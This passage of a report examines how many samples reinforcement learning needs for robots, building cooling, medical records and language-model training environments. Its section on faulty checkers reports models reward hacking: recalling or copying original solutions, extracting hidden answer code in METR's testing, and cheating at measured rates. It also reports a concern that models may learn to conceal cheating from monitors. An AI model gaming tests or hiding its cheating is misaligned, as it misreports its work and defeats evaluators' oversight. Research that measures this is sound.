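| 10 seconds | 3.2 million | 3.5 days | 9 hours |
| 1 hour | 8,760 | 3.4 years | 4.4 months |
| 1 month | 12 | 2,500 years | 267 years |

Even the first row is optimistic. If a person needs another ten seconds to reset the scene after each attempt and works 2,000 hours a year, the yearly total falls from 3.2 million attempts to 360,000.

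Extra copies of a real system help most when comparing policies that are already finished. A group of hospitals with 3,200 suitable patients could compare two month-long treatments in a month. Learning benefits less, because the policy can improve only after results come in. Suppose an automated laboratory runs 96 experiments at once and each batch takes a day. It gets about 35,000 results a year, but it can use them to choose better experiments only 365 times.

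### A fleet of grasping robots

Tasks that take a few seconds are the easiest to learn on real equipment, and picking up objects was an early success. In *QT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) trained seven robot arms at Google to grasp objects from a bin. Each robot saw the bin through a camera over its shoulder and received a reward of 1 for lifting an object and 0 for failing. It checked whether it had succeeded by dropping the object back and comparing images of the bin before and after. Dropping the object also refilled the bin, so the robots could score their attempts and do most resets without human help. People replaced the objects every four hours during the working day and left the robots unattended at night and at weekends.

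Seven robots made 580,000 attempts over four months, using about 800 robot-hours. They would have reached 800 hours in under five days of continuous running, so most of the four months apparently went to other work. The data came from several experiments, each reusing data from the earlier ones.

This reuse was possible because QT-Opt is an off-policy algorithm. Its network estimates the eventual reward from an image and a proposed movement. Because the network can evaluate any movement, it can learn from attempts by older policies. The first attempts came from a simple script that succeeded 15–30% of the time. To choose a movement, the program draws 64 candidates, keeps the six with the highest estimates, draws 64 more like them, and picks the best.

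Trained only on these records, the policy picked up unfamiliar objects in 87% of attempts. Adding about 5% more data, 28,000 attempts collected with the latest policy as it trained, raised this to 96% and removed more than two-thirds of the failures. Kalashnikov and colleagues think the new attempts quickly corrected the network's overly optimistic estimates of some movements. A policy that always takes the movement with the highest estimate tends to find the ones the network overrates, and older policies may never have tried them. An optimizer exploits a simulator's errors in much the same way, but here the robot could check the estimate by trying the movement.

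Fixed records also let the team train new designs without collecting more grasps. They first tested ideas in a simulator, then repeated the most promising ones on the real data. The project therefore relied on simulation to rule out bad ideas, even though it trained its final policy on real equipment.

*Quantile QT-Opt for Risk-Aware Vision-Based Robotic Grasping* (2019) trained the same algorithm for a different robot, using about 560,000 recorded episodes. The robot succeeded in 70% of attempts to clear a bin of six objects. The original system succeeded in 76% on a bin of 28, with extra data from its latest policy, but the two tests are not directly comparable.

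### Demonstrations and corrections

Few tasks reset themselves as neatly as grasping. To insert a memory card into a computer, a robot has to make a precise sequence of movements, and random ones will almost never succeed. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the practice needed by having a person guide the robot. Their system, HIL-SERL, learns a task as follows:

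1. An operator moves the robot by remote control to produce about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. This takes around five minutes. A network trained on these images then supplies the reward, 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise.
2. The operator demonstrates the task 20–30 times.
3. The robot practises while the operator watches and takes over when it gets stuck or is about to make a serious mistake.
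4. The algorithm trains on equal shares of human and robot experience, and the operator intervenes less as the robot improves.

The first step replaces hand-designed rewards but introduces a new source of error. The network is usually more than 95% accurate, and the team collected extra examples when it misclassified failures as successes. Without that correction, the robot could learn to produce failures that the network classifies as successes, much like the agent that tipped over the red block.

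Training took 1 to 2.5 hours for 11 of the 12 individual skills and 6 hours for the other, fitting a timing belt. Every final policy succeeded in all 100 test attempts, which implies a true success rate of at least about 97%. For most tasks, the researchers also trained a policy to imitate the human, using the same number of demonstrations and a similar number of corrections.

| Task | Training time | Success by imitation | Success with HIL-SERL |
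|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting a solid-state drive | 1 hour | 79% | 100% |
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Assembling a car dashboard | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |

The comparison shows that human help alone wasn't enough. Reinforcement learning also made the robot faster, and it averaged 5.4 seconds per task compared with 9.6 for imitation. The demonstrations get the robot near a solution, and practice then teaches it to recover from small errors and waste less time.

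When the robot practiced without demonstrations or corrections, it never succeeded at any of the three tasks used for this test. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it always flipped an object in a pan, inserted the memory card 48% of the time, and never assembled the dashboard. The value of corrections therefore depends on the task. The team didn't use corrections for knocking a block out of a tower with a whip, because a person can't usefully intervene in such a fast movement.

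HIL-SERL learned in far fewer attempts than QT-Opt, since two hours allows only about 700 ten-second attempts. Much of the difference comes from narrower tasks. QT-Opt had to grasp objects it had never seen, while HIL-SERL trained a separate policy for each task, and the robot often began with the part already in its gripper. HIL-SERL also needed less practice because it had help from a person, who has to stay nearby for most of the training. Recent work still relies on human help. For example, *ReF-HIL* (2026) begins each of its five tasks with 20 demonstrations and then depends on human corrections.

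### Robot models that improve in use

A robot can start much closer to success if it has already learned from other robots and tasks. Vision-language-action models are large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes one such model from the company Physical Intelligence. Its pretraining data included tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robot. The team then improved it through practice on individual tasks, such as folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso.

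These tasks are long, so a mistake may show up only much later. Physical Intelligence gives the example of a robot that can't fit the filter holder into an espresso machine because it had picked the holder up at the wrong angle. A label of success or failure at the end doesn't identify the bad grasp. The team therefore trained a second network, the value function, to estimate how close the robot is to finishing. For a stretch of $N$ steps starting at step $t$, the advantage of the robot's actions is

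$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

where $r_k$ is the reward at each step and $V(o)$ is the value estimated from observation $o$. Suppose every step costs one point and the value is minus the number of steps left. If ten steps of work reduce the estimated remaining time from 100 steps to 80, the advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = +10. If the robot fumbles and the estimate stays at 100, the advantage is −10.

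After each round of practice, people label every attempt as a success or failure, and they may also take over during practice to correct mistakes. The model trains on both good and bad actions, with an extra input that marks which are which. When the model is in use, engineers set this input to "good". This approach makes fuller use of expensive data than methods that ignore most unsuccessful actions.

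Practice more than doubled the robot's hourly completions on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved its failure rate. The robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping, and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours. Long runs are evidence of reliability, though they don't show how often a single attempt fails. The practice also followed demonstrations that would take one robot years to perform, and the robot's ability to learn each new task with little further effort depends on them.

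Robots can also focus their practice on the difficult part of a task. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence described a method for improving one difficult stage of a skill, such as lining up a screwdriver with a screw, using a few hours or even minutes of data. Practicing a short stage lets the robot make more attempts per hour and leaves fewer actions between a mistake and its result.

Other groups collect experience from many robots at once. *Learning while Deploying* (2026) used 16 two-armed robots to improve a single policy for eight tasks, including restocking groceries and some that take three to five minutes. The policy reached an average success rate of 95%, with help from human corrections.

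In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), experts first trained a policy with demonstrations and corrections. The policy then learned only from the actions of up to 96 robots, in an attempt to avoid further corrections. When a robot failed, the program took about three seconds of its recording from just before the end and searched the fleet's successful attempts for similar moments. It then trained the policy more often on what the robots had done in those moments.

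On phone packing, a multi-stage task, the success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. Final rates across all five tasks were between 93.3% and 99.2%. Each policy made 120 test attempts on two robots that had collected none of the training data, so the improvement wasn't limited to the robots used in training. Larger fleets generally did better, but each robot worked for the same length of time regardless of fleet size, so larger fleets also collected more data. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether a small fleet could catch up by working longer.

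Running 96 robots also creates work. Something failed every 22 minutes on average, or about once every 35 hours for each robot, though restarting robots individually kept the lost time to 1.3%. People still labelled every attempt and reset every scene. The method doesn't require more skilled operators as the fleet grows, but each added robot means more labelling and resetting. Even running nonstop, 96 robots would gather only 96 days of experience a day, compared with 112 years in the earlier simulated example. Fleets work because the policy can already do most of the task when fleet training begins.

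### Cooling buildings with 300 samples a day

Most large buildings have only one cooling plant, so an agent can't collect data from several at once. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes BCOOLER, an agent that DeepMind and Google tested at two sites with Trane, a supplier of building controls. One site's plant cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other's cooled a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

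Every five minutes, BCOOLER read 50 measurements and chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and which machines to run. Its reward was the negative of the energy used. The team had no accurate simulator of either plant, and building one takes a lot of work. At this rate the agent collected only about 300 samples a day, and the building managers expected it to match the existing controller within a few weeks.

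The team had up to a year of records from the existing controller, but these were of little use. That controller followed fixed rules, so many of its settings never changed. The network learned to predict energy use from the weather and the building's load, often without using the settings. Its predictions matched the records well, but the agent couldn't use it to predict what would happen if a setting changed. *A Simulation Suite for Tackling Applied Reinforcement Learning Challenges* (Mankowitz and Dulac-Arnold, 2020) describes this as a common problem with logged data. QT-Opt's records were more useful because the robots had tried many different movements.

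The researchers responded by favouring data that BCOOLER had collected itself, which covered a wider range of settings. They also used engineering knowledge to test the network before it controlled anything, which required no new samples from the plant. For example, they raised or lowered one temperature setting in the network's input by half a degree Fahrenheit and checked whether the predicted change in energy use matched what experts expected.

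To choose settings, BCOOLER generated about 100,000 combinations that satisfied 59 fixed limits, then discarded any that seemed likely to break 24 further limits on quantities such as temperature. A group of neural networks predicted the energy use of the rest. The agent usually chose a combination for which the predictions were low and similar, but it sometimes explored one for which they differed. Each day the team retrained the networks on all the data collected so far.

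The trial lasted three months at each site. BCOOLER and the existing controller ran on alternate days so that both had similar weather. The researchers ignored the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with a similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than the existing controller at one site and 13% less at the other, and kept the occupants about as comfortable.

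BCOOLER controlled the cooling system on alternate days for three months, and would have collected about 13,000 samples on those days. The simulator used to train ANYmal produced that many in about a tenth of a second. BCOOLER could manage with so few because it only had to improve on a controller that already worked, and because engineers had chosen its inputs, limits and tests. The team also left out decisions with slow effects, such as the order in which the cooling machines start. That order can change only every few weeks, so the agent would have had few chances to learn from it.

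The savings are convincing because they were measured against the existing controller, and they may be understated because engineers had tuned that controller before the trial. They may not hold all year, because the trials took place between the warm and cool seasons and BCOOLER saved less on hot days. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classifies the work as two field experiments rather than as evidence of broad and lasting use.

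Slow feedback also limited what the researchers could learn about their own method. The savings grew during the trial, but this could have come from learning, software repairs or cooler weather. To find out which parts of the system mattered, they would have had to run different versions side by side for long enough to average out the effects of the weather, and they didn't have time to do this even once.

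### Judging a treatment from hospital records

Medicine has many patient records, but an agent usually can't test its own treatment choices on patients. Komorowski and colleagues (2018) trained a policy on intensive-care records to choose doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Critics objected that researchers can't reliably tell from records whether such a policy would choose better treatments than doctors do.

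The difficulty is that each record shows what happened under the doctor's decisions. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues name importance sampling as the simplest way to evaluate a different policy. It gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the new policy would have chosen:

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} G_i \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_B(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}$$

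Here $n$ is the number of patients, $G_i$ is the outcome for patient $i$, and $T$ is the number of decisions. The fraction compares how likely the new policy $\pi$ and the doctors' policy $\pi_B$ are to choose the treatment the patient received.

Suppose a treatment involves ten decisions, and at each one the doctors have a 50% chance of choosing what the new policy would choose. On average, only one patient in 1,024 will receive treatment that matches the new policy on all ten decisions. With records from 10,000 patients, the estimate of the new policy's survival rate would be based on about ten of them. If eight of those ten survived, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 44% to 97%. Each further decision would halve the number of matching patients. If the doctors never chose some treatment, as the old cooling controller never tried some settings, the records contain no information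 about its effects.

Researchers can get steadier estimates by training a model to predict how patients respond, but the model's errors then affect those estimates, as they would with any simulator. Missing information can also bias the estimates. Doctors may give higher doses to patients who look worse in ways the records don't mention, which makes high doses seem more harmful than they are, and collecting more records of the same kind wouldn't correct this.

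A randomized trial avoids both problems because chance decides who receives which treatment, but it is slow and expensive. Detecting a rise in survival from 50% to 55% would take about 3,200 patients, and the trial would evaluate only one version of the policy. BCOOLER could keep learning during its trial because a bad decision mostly wasted electricity and the old controller took over the next day, whereas a patient harmed by a bad dose may not recover even after a doctor takes over.

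## Language models trained in software environments

Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, first learn to predict text and then practise in software environments by reinforcement learning. Unlike a hospital patient, a computer can be restored to an earlier state. Developers can also run thousands of identical copies, and a program can often judge the results. For a 2026 report from the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at companies that build these environments. They describe the supply of good environments and tasks as a key bottleneck for improving the models.

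### A task, a machine and a checker

A typical coding task starts from a software project with a known bug. The model receives a description of the bug and a copy of the project in a container, a package of files and programs that starts in the same state every time. It can read and edit files, run commands and see their output. When it finishes, a checker runs the project's tests and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. For the next attempt, the developer's software deletes the container and starts a fresh one.

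The language model is the policy, each command is an action, and the command's output is the next observation. *Elastic Horizon* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) formally defines such tasks as ones in which the model sees only part of the machine's state, a single reward comes at the end, and an attempt that reaches the step limit counts as a failure.

For many mathematics problems, the model doesn't need a machine to work on. It writes out its reasoning and an answer, and the checker compares the answer with the known one. Computer-use environments are more elaborate. In one of Barber and Denain's examples, the model clicks through a copy of Airbnb to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on given dates. A copy of a spreadsheet program can support hundreds of different tasks, while a coding environment often contains only one task because a new project takes little work to set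 up.

A coding environment uses a real operating system and a real programming language. A program that crashes in the container would normally crash elsewhere too, so there is little of the sim-to-real gap found in robotics. The approximate parts are the checker, the copied websites and any simulated people.

### From many attempts to a changed model

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained models mainly on mathematics problems. Their standard setup updates the model as follows:

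1. The model makes 16 attempts at each of 48 problems, or 768 in total. It writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, with up to 12,288 for reasoning and 2,048 for the solution.
2. The checker gives each attempt a reward.
3. For each attempt, the algorithm calculates an advantage, which measures how much better it did than the other attempts at the same problem.
4. The algorithm drops any problem on which all 16 attempts received the same reward, because there is nothing to compare.
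5. It adjusts the network so that the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and those in attempts with a negative advantage become less likely.

In a common version, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the 16 rewards. If four attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If only one succeeds, its advantage is about +3.9. A rare success therefore has a strong effect on the model, even if it came from a mistake in the checker.

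Every token in an attempt has the same advantage, so training on a failed attempt makes a sound idea in it less likely along with the error that spoiled it. Only averaging over many attempts can separate the two. Hilton and colleagues' analysis of long horizons describes the same kind of noise.

The tasks also have to be the right difficulty. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a model to succeed at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2% success rate, the chance of at least one success is only 28% in 16 attempts and 73% in 64. Once the rate reaches about 70%, developers might discard the task. Developers of language models therefore have to keep supplying harder tasks, whereas self-play in Go kept the games close without extra work.

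### Exact and approximate checkers

A proof verifier is the closest thing in this field to the rules of Go. The model writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and the verifier checks every step against the rules of logic. Unless the verifier has a bug, any proof it accepts is valid. The verifier can't check whether the formal statement matches the question the mathematician had in mind, so a mistranslation can lead to a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Checking only the final answer is less strict, because a model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning.

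Unit tests run a program on a limited set of cases, so a program may pass them and still fail on other cases. A correct program may fail the tests because they require a particular function name. Unit tests also don't measure qualities that programmers care about. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions can pass the same tests, although some are better designed than others.

More accurate copies of websites cost more. Barber and Denain cite prices of about $20,000 for an ordinary copy and $300,000 for a better copy of a complex product such as the workplace chat program Slack. One laboratory researcher complained that many builders use AI to quickly generate buggy websites that are useless for training. A model trained on such a copy may learn to work around faults that the real site doesn't have.

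Some tasks also need a user who answers questions or changes their mind. Developers can give another language model a description of a customer and have it play the part. This simulated customer may be more patient or more precise than a real one, much as the simulated drivers in self-play had habits that people don't share. A language model can also act as the checker by scoring the work against written criteria, but any mistakes it makes become mistakes in the reward.

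### What attempts and environments cost

The environment usually takes little computation compared with the language model, which has to generate every token of every attempt. In the formula of Hilton and colleagues, the network's term $N$ is far larger than the environment's term $N_e$. Faster containers would therefore save little money, just as a faster simulator would have saved little in the recent Stratego and Generals.io projects.

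The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, reports that the first version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, used about 12,000 tokens on a competition mathematics problem. Ord guesses that software tasks that take a person an hour or two need about a million tokens. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 500,000 tokens per task. The times in the table are based on an assumed 100 tokens a second and exclude time spent running commands and tests.

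| Attempt | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics problem | 12,000 | 2 minutes |
| Task in Mechanize's estimate | 500,000 | 1 hour 23 minutes |
| Long software task in Ord's estimate | 1 million | 2 hours 47 minutes |

Running more copies doesn't shorten these times. Khatri and colleagues' longest run made 7,400 updates, which would take 14 months if each had to wait for a fresh set of 500,000-token attempts. They reduced the waiting by having some chips generate attempts continuously while others updated the network. An attempt could then come from a version of the model up to eight updates old. Training this way took less computation and reached about the same final performance as a more conventional schedule.

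Limiting the length of attempts also helps. Zhang and colleagues found that success on two sets of software tasks rose with the number of steps allowed per attempt and then levelled off, while the computation required kept rising. Their method sets the limit slightly above the length that 90% of recent successful attempts stay within. It used up to 25% fewer tokens per update on one set and had the highest success rates of the methods they compared.

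Estimates of the cost of training on a task differ widely. Mechanize, which sells environments, assumes 64 attempts at $7.50 each, based on $15 per million tokens. That is $480 per task for one training run, or $2,400 if developers use the task in five runs. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) guesses 100 to 1,000 long attempts at $0.10 to $1 each, or $10 to $1,000 per task. Mechanize's price per attempt is well above Redwood's. The company uses its estimate to argue that laboratories should pay more for good tasks, so it has an interest in a high figure.

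Building a task can cost as much as training on it. Most of Barber and Denain's interviewees who gave a price quoted $200 to $2,000 per task, though a few complex tasks can cost $20,000. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five. Much of the work goes into checking, since models find ways to pass without doing the task, such as looking up the solution in later versions of the project. One founder said that making a checker robust against this takes "many many iterations".

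Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, by the venture capital firm Wing, estimates that Anthropic's actual spending was in the tens of millions a year, though Wing doesn't have the company's accounts. Even $1 billion would be small compared with computing costs. Barber and Denain put OpenAI's projected 2026 spending on computation for research and development at about $19 billion.

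### How much a pass or fail can teach

Ord argues that long attempts give a model very little information for the computation they use. He compares them with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Picking one token out of 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information, so a model can learn at most that much from each token. A partly trained model learns less because it can already guess much of the text, and Ord estimates that it gains about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining.

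A pass or fail gives at most one bit for the whole attempt. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the average information in the result is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A pass-or-fail result provides an average of one bit of information at a success rate of 50% and only 0.14 bits at 2%. One bit spread over 10,000 tokens is 0.0001 bits per token, and over a million tokens it is 0.000001. Ord estimates that the overall reduction in information compared with pretraining is a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

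He cautions that his figures are upper limits, and that a model may learn less than this from either kind of training. He adds that partial credit would raise the limit for reinforcement learning, and that some information matters more than other information. Whether a program works, for example, matters more than the exact wording of a hasty internet comment.

The amount of information needed also depends on what the model can already do. A network that starts from nothing has to learn everything from its rewards, but a pretrained model may already produce a good solution occasionally. Picking the best of 1,000 strategies it already has takes only about 10 bits. Ord explains the method's success similarly, suggesting that reinforcement learning can make a model very good at the tasks it is trained on, while the low flow of information prevents the broad gains that came from pretraining.

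A model can use extra computation in training or when it answers a question, by reasoning for longer. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord separately estimates that it takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more computation at the time of answering. The estimate comes mainly from two performance charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. On a mathematics competition, 100 times more reasoning raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more training raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

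Ord's online essay *How well does RL scale* extends the calculation to the gains between successive GPT models, each of which used about 100 times more pretraining. Ord assumes, partly from Jones's experiments with Hex, that 1,000 times more reasoning is equivalent to one such step. He squares that number to get a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. Jones's factor of 15 for each tenfold increase in training would instead give about 225 for one step, or about 50,000 when squared, so the estimate is very sensitive to its assumptions.

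Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the o1 charts have few data points and no numbers on the horizontal axis. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the total cost. Better algorithms and tasks have probably improved the returns since then. The cost of reaching a fixed level of performance also falls quickly. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, one OpenAI model needed 43 million tokens in April 2025, and a later one needed 5 million in December. The cost fell only about threefold because the newer model's tokens were more expensive. Epoch AI accepts Ord's point that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from longer answers, which users must pay for each time they use the model.

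### Measured scaling curves

Khatri and colleagues provide better data than the o1 charts. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure how success on mathematics problems rises with training. They kept 1,000 problems out of training and tested the model on them every 100 updates. Its success rate $R_C$ after an amount of compute $C$ closely followed

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

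Here $R_0$ is the starting rate, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. With $B = 2$, close to the value for their best method, a model has made 10% of that gain at a third of $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 90% at three times $C_{\text{mid}}$. Beyond that, practising on the same problems adds little.

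A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run accurately predicted the next 50,000. Methods with higher ceilings sometimes overtook ones that had looked good early. In one comparison, computing the network's last layer at higher precision raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%, because the chips that generated attempts and the chips that updated the network had been computing slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. The change made little difference for the same model once the other improvements were in place.

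Longer attempts and larger batches also raised the ceiling. A larger model exceeded the smaller one's performance with one-sixth as much reinforcement learning. In these experiments, the quality of the algorithm and the pretrained model affected how much a developer could gain from a given set of tasks. The curves support both Ord's view that returns diminish and Epoch AI's reply that a better method can change the returns a good deal.

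The test problems came from the same collection as the training problems. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted similar curves and then trained for nearly twice as long. The predictions held up well for mathematics but were less reliable for coding and planning. A straight line against the logarithm of compute fitted the early data about as well as Khatri and colleagues' curve, so a short run may not be enough to locate the ceiling.

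### When the checker is wrong

A checker that gives the wrong verdict is an inaccurate simulator. In the simulation lemma this is a reward error, and when rewards are 0 or 1, a wrong verdict is the largest possible error. A test that rejects correct work has much the same effect as the missing gate in Jiang's grid: all attempts fail, the algorithm drops the task, and the computation is wasted. A test that accepts bad work is more dangerous, because training makes the shortcut more common. If one attempt in 16 uses the shortcut and the others fail, that attempt receives the very large advantage given to a rare success.

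OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an idea of how common such errors are. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 coding problems from real projects that engineers had already screened for quality. OpenAI examined 138 that its o3 model didn't solve consistently over 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each one, and found serious flaws in at least 59.4%. That rate doesn't apply to the full set, because OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed. The roughly 82 flawed problems make up 16% of all 500, and the problems OpenAI didn't examine may include others.

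In 35.5% of the examined problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. One description covered a single bug, but the tests checked fixes for three.

A model can pass such tests if it has seen the original solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled the release notes that introduced a parameter the hidden tests required. Every model OpenAI checked for prior exposure could reproduce parts of some problems or solutions from memory.

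OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 (27.4%) of the benchmark's 731 public tasks broken, while human engineers judged 249 (34.1%) broken. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable as written.

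The best models still passed 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, models must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some of these tasks have tests that accept incomplete work, and in others a model may have guessed or remembered the hidden requirement. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

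These audits covered benchmarks, not the private tasks that laboratories train on. But many coding tasks used for training have the same form, so they probably have similar faults unless someone has checked them at least as carefully.

Cheating also makes it harder to measure what training has achieved. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. R&D World gives the three resulting estimates of Sol's time horizon.

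| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Counted it as failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Discarded those attempts | 71 hours (range 13 to 11,400) |
| Counted it as success | More than 270 hours |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. When a model cheats on a task, the attempt gives no evidence about whether it could have done the task honestly. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that discarding such attempts doesn't solve the problem, because it removes data from some of the most informative tasks. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original chart. At that rate, the difference due to the scoring rule equals about a year and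 a half of progress.

Developers seem able to reduce cheating. On a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, cheating rates in October 2026 ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. The security company Gray Swan later found rates between 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. The two tests use different tasks, so their percentages aren't comparable. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on the first test, warns that training under supervision may also teach models to evade monitoring. If so, a low measured rate could partly reflect better concealment.

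### Language models that imitate the environment

Copying every useful program by hand is slow, so researchers have also used language models to simulate programs. If an agent searches for flights, the language model writes a plausible list of results. In *ToolAlpaca*, Tang, Deng and colleagues (2023) had language models play both the users and the software tools, then trained smaller models to imitate the resulting conversations. As in the robot experiments of Jin and colleagues, a model trained by imitation is less likely to exploit the simulator's errors than one trained by reinforcement learning.

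If an agent deletes a file on a real computer, the file stays deleted, but a model imitating a computer has to keep every later reply consistent with the deletion. Errors can build up over a long attempt, as they do in the video models used for robots. If the same model also judges whether the agent succeeded, training may reward the agent for convincing the model that it completed a task when it didn't.

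For most coding tasks, running the real program is more accurate and takes less compute than having a large network predict its output. Using a network as an imitation makes more sense for things that developers can't copy, such as a customer or a paid service with private code. Language models can also write ordinary programs that serve as the environment. An engineer can test and correct such a program, and it behaves consistently afterwards, much like the small simulators that agents wrote for the games in ARC-AGI-3.

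### Tasks without a checker

If Ord is right that reinforcement learning mainly improves the tasks a model practises, gains in mathematics and coding should carry over only partly to other work. Cheng and colleagues tested how far gains spread among automatically scored tasks by training two open models, Qwen and Gemma, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but did not improve its results on every task.

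To explain this, they compared the strategies that Qwen used before and after training, taking 16 answers to each of 240 questions. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Training on mathematics seems to make a model favour some of its strategies, so it does better on tasks that suit them and worse on tasks that need others. After training, 12.7% of the answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in the original model's answers to the same question. These strategies weren't necessarily new, since 16 answers can easily miss one that the model rarely uses.

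Training can make a model more reliable while reducing the range of problems it can solve. On several tasks, especially in mathematics, the trained models succeeded more often on a single attempt but solved fewer problems when allowed 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, however, a task at which Qwen had rarely succeeded before training, the success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% on one attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024.

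Work that needs human judgement is harder to study, because people have to score it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America, the update found continued exponential progress on some capabilities but weaker performance on tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Coding practice may still have helped with these tasks, since the models may have been even worse at them before.

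In the same month, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two that led its index of model capabilities. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that automatic scoring favours tidy tasks and so makes models look more capable than they are in ordinary work. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which, from June to October, the length of real tasks that models complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than in forecasts based on METR's chart.

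Performance on less tidy work has still improved quickly. The Center for AI Safety tests models on projects from freelance websites, and IT Brew reports that the best models' success rate rose from 2.5% to about 20% in a year. Some of this improvement may have transferred from training on coding and mathematics. But laboratories have also been buying environments for office work, so they may have trained models on tasks much closer to these projects.

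## What follows for forecasting

Skills learned by training on tasks that a program can check seem to transfer only partly to other work. If so, AI will master some kinds of work much earlier than others, and forecasters need a way to tell which. Several have tried to predict this from how long feedback takes to arrive, how easy the work is to check, or whether a suitable training environment exists.

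### Cotra's effective horizon length

The most detailed attempt is Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. Cotra wanted to know how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" model, one that could make the economy grow about ten times as fast. Her main formula is

$$\text{training compute} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

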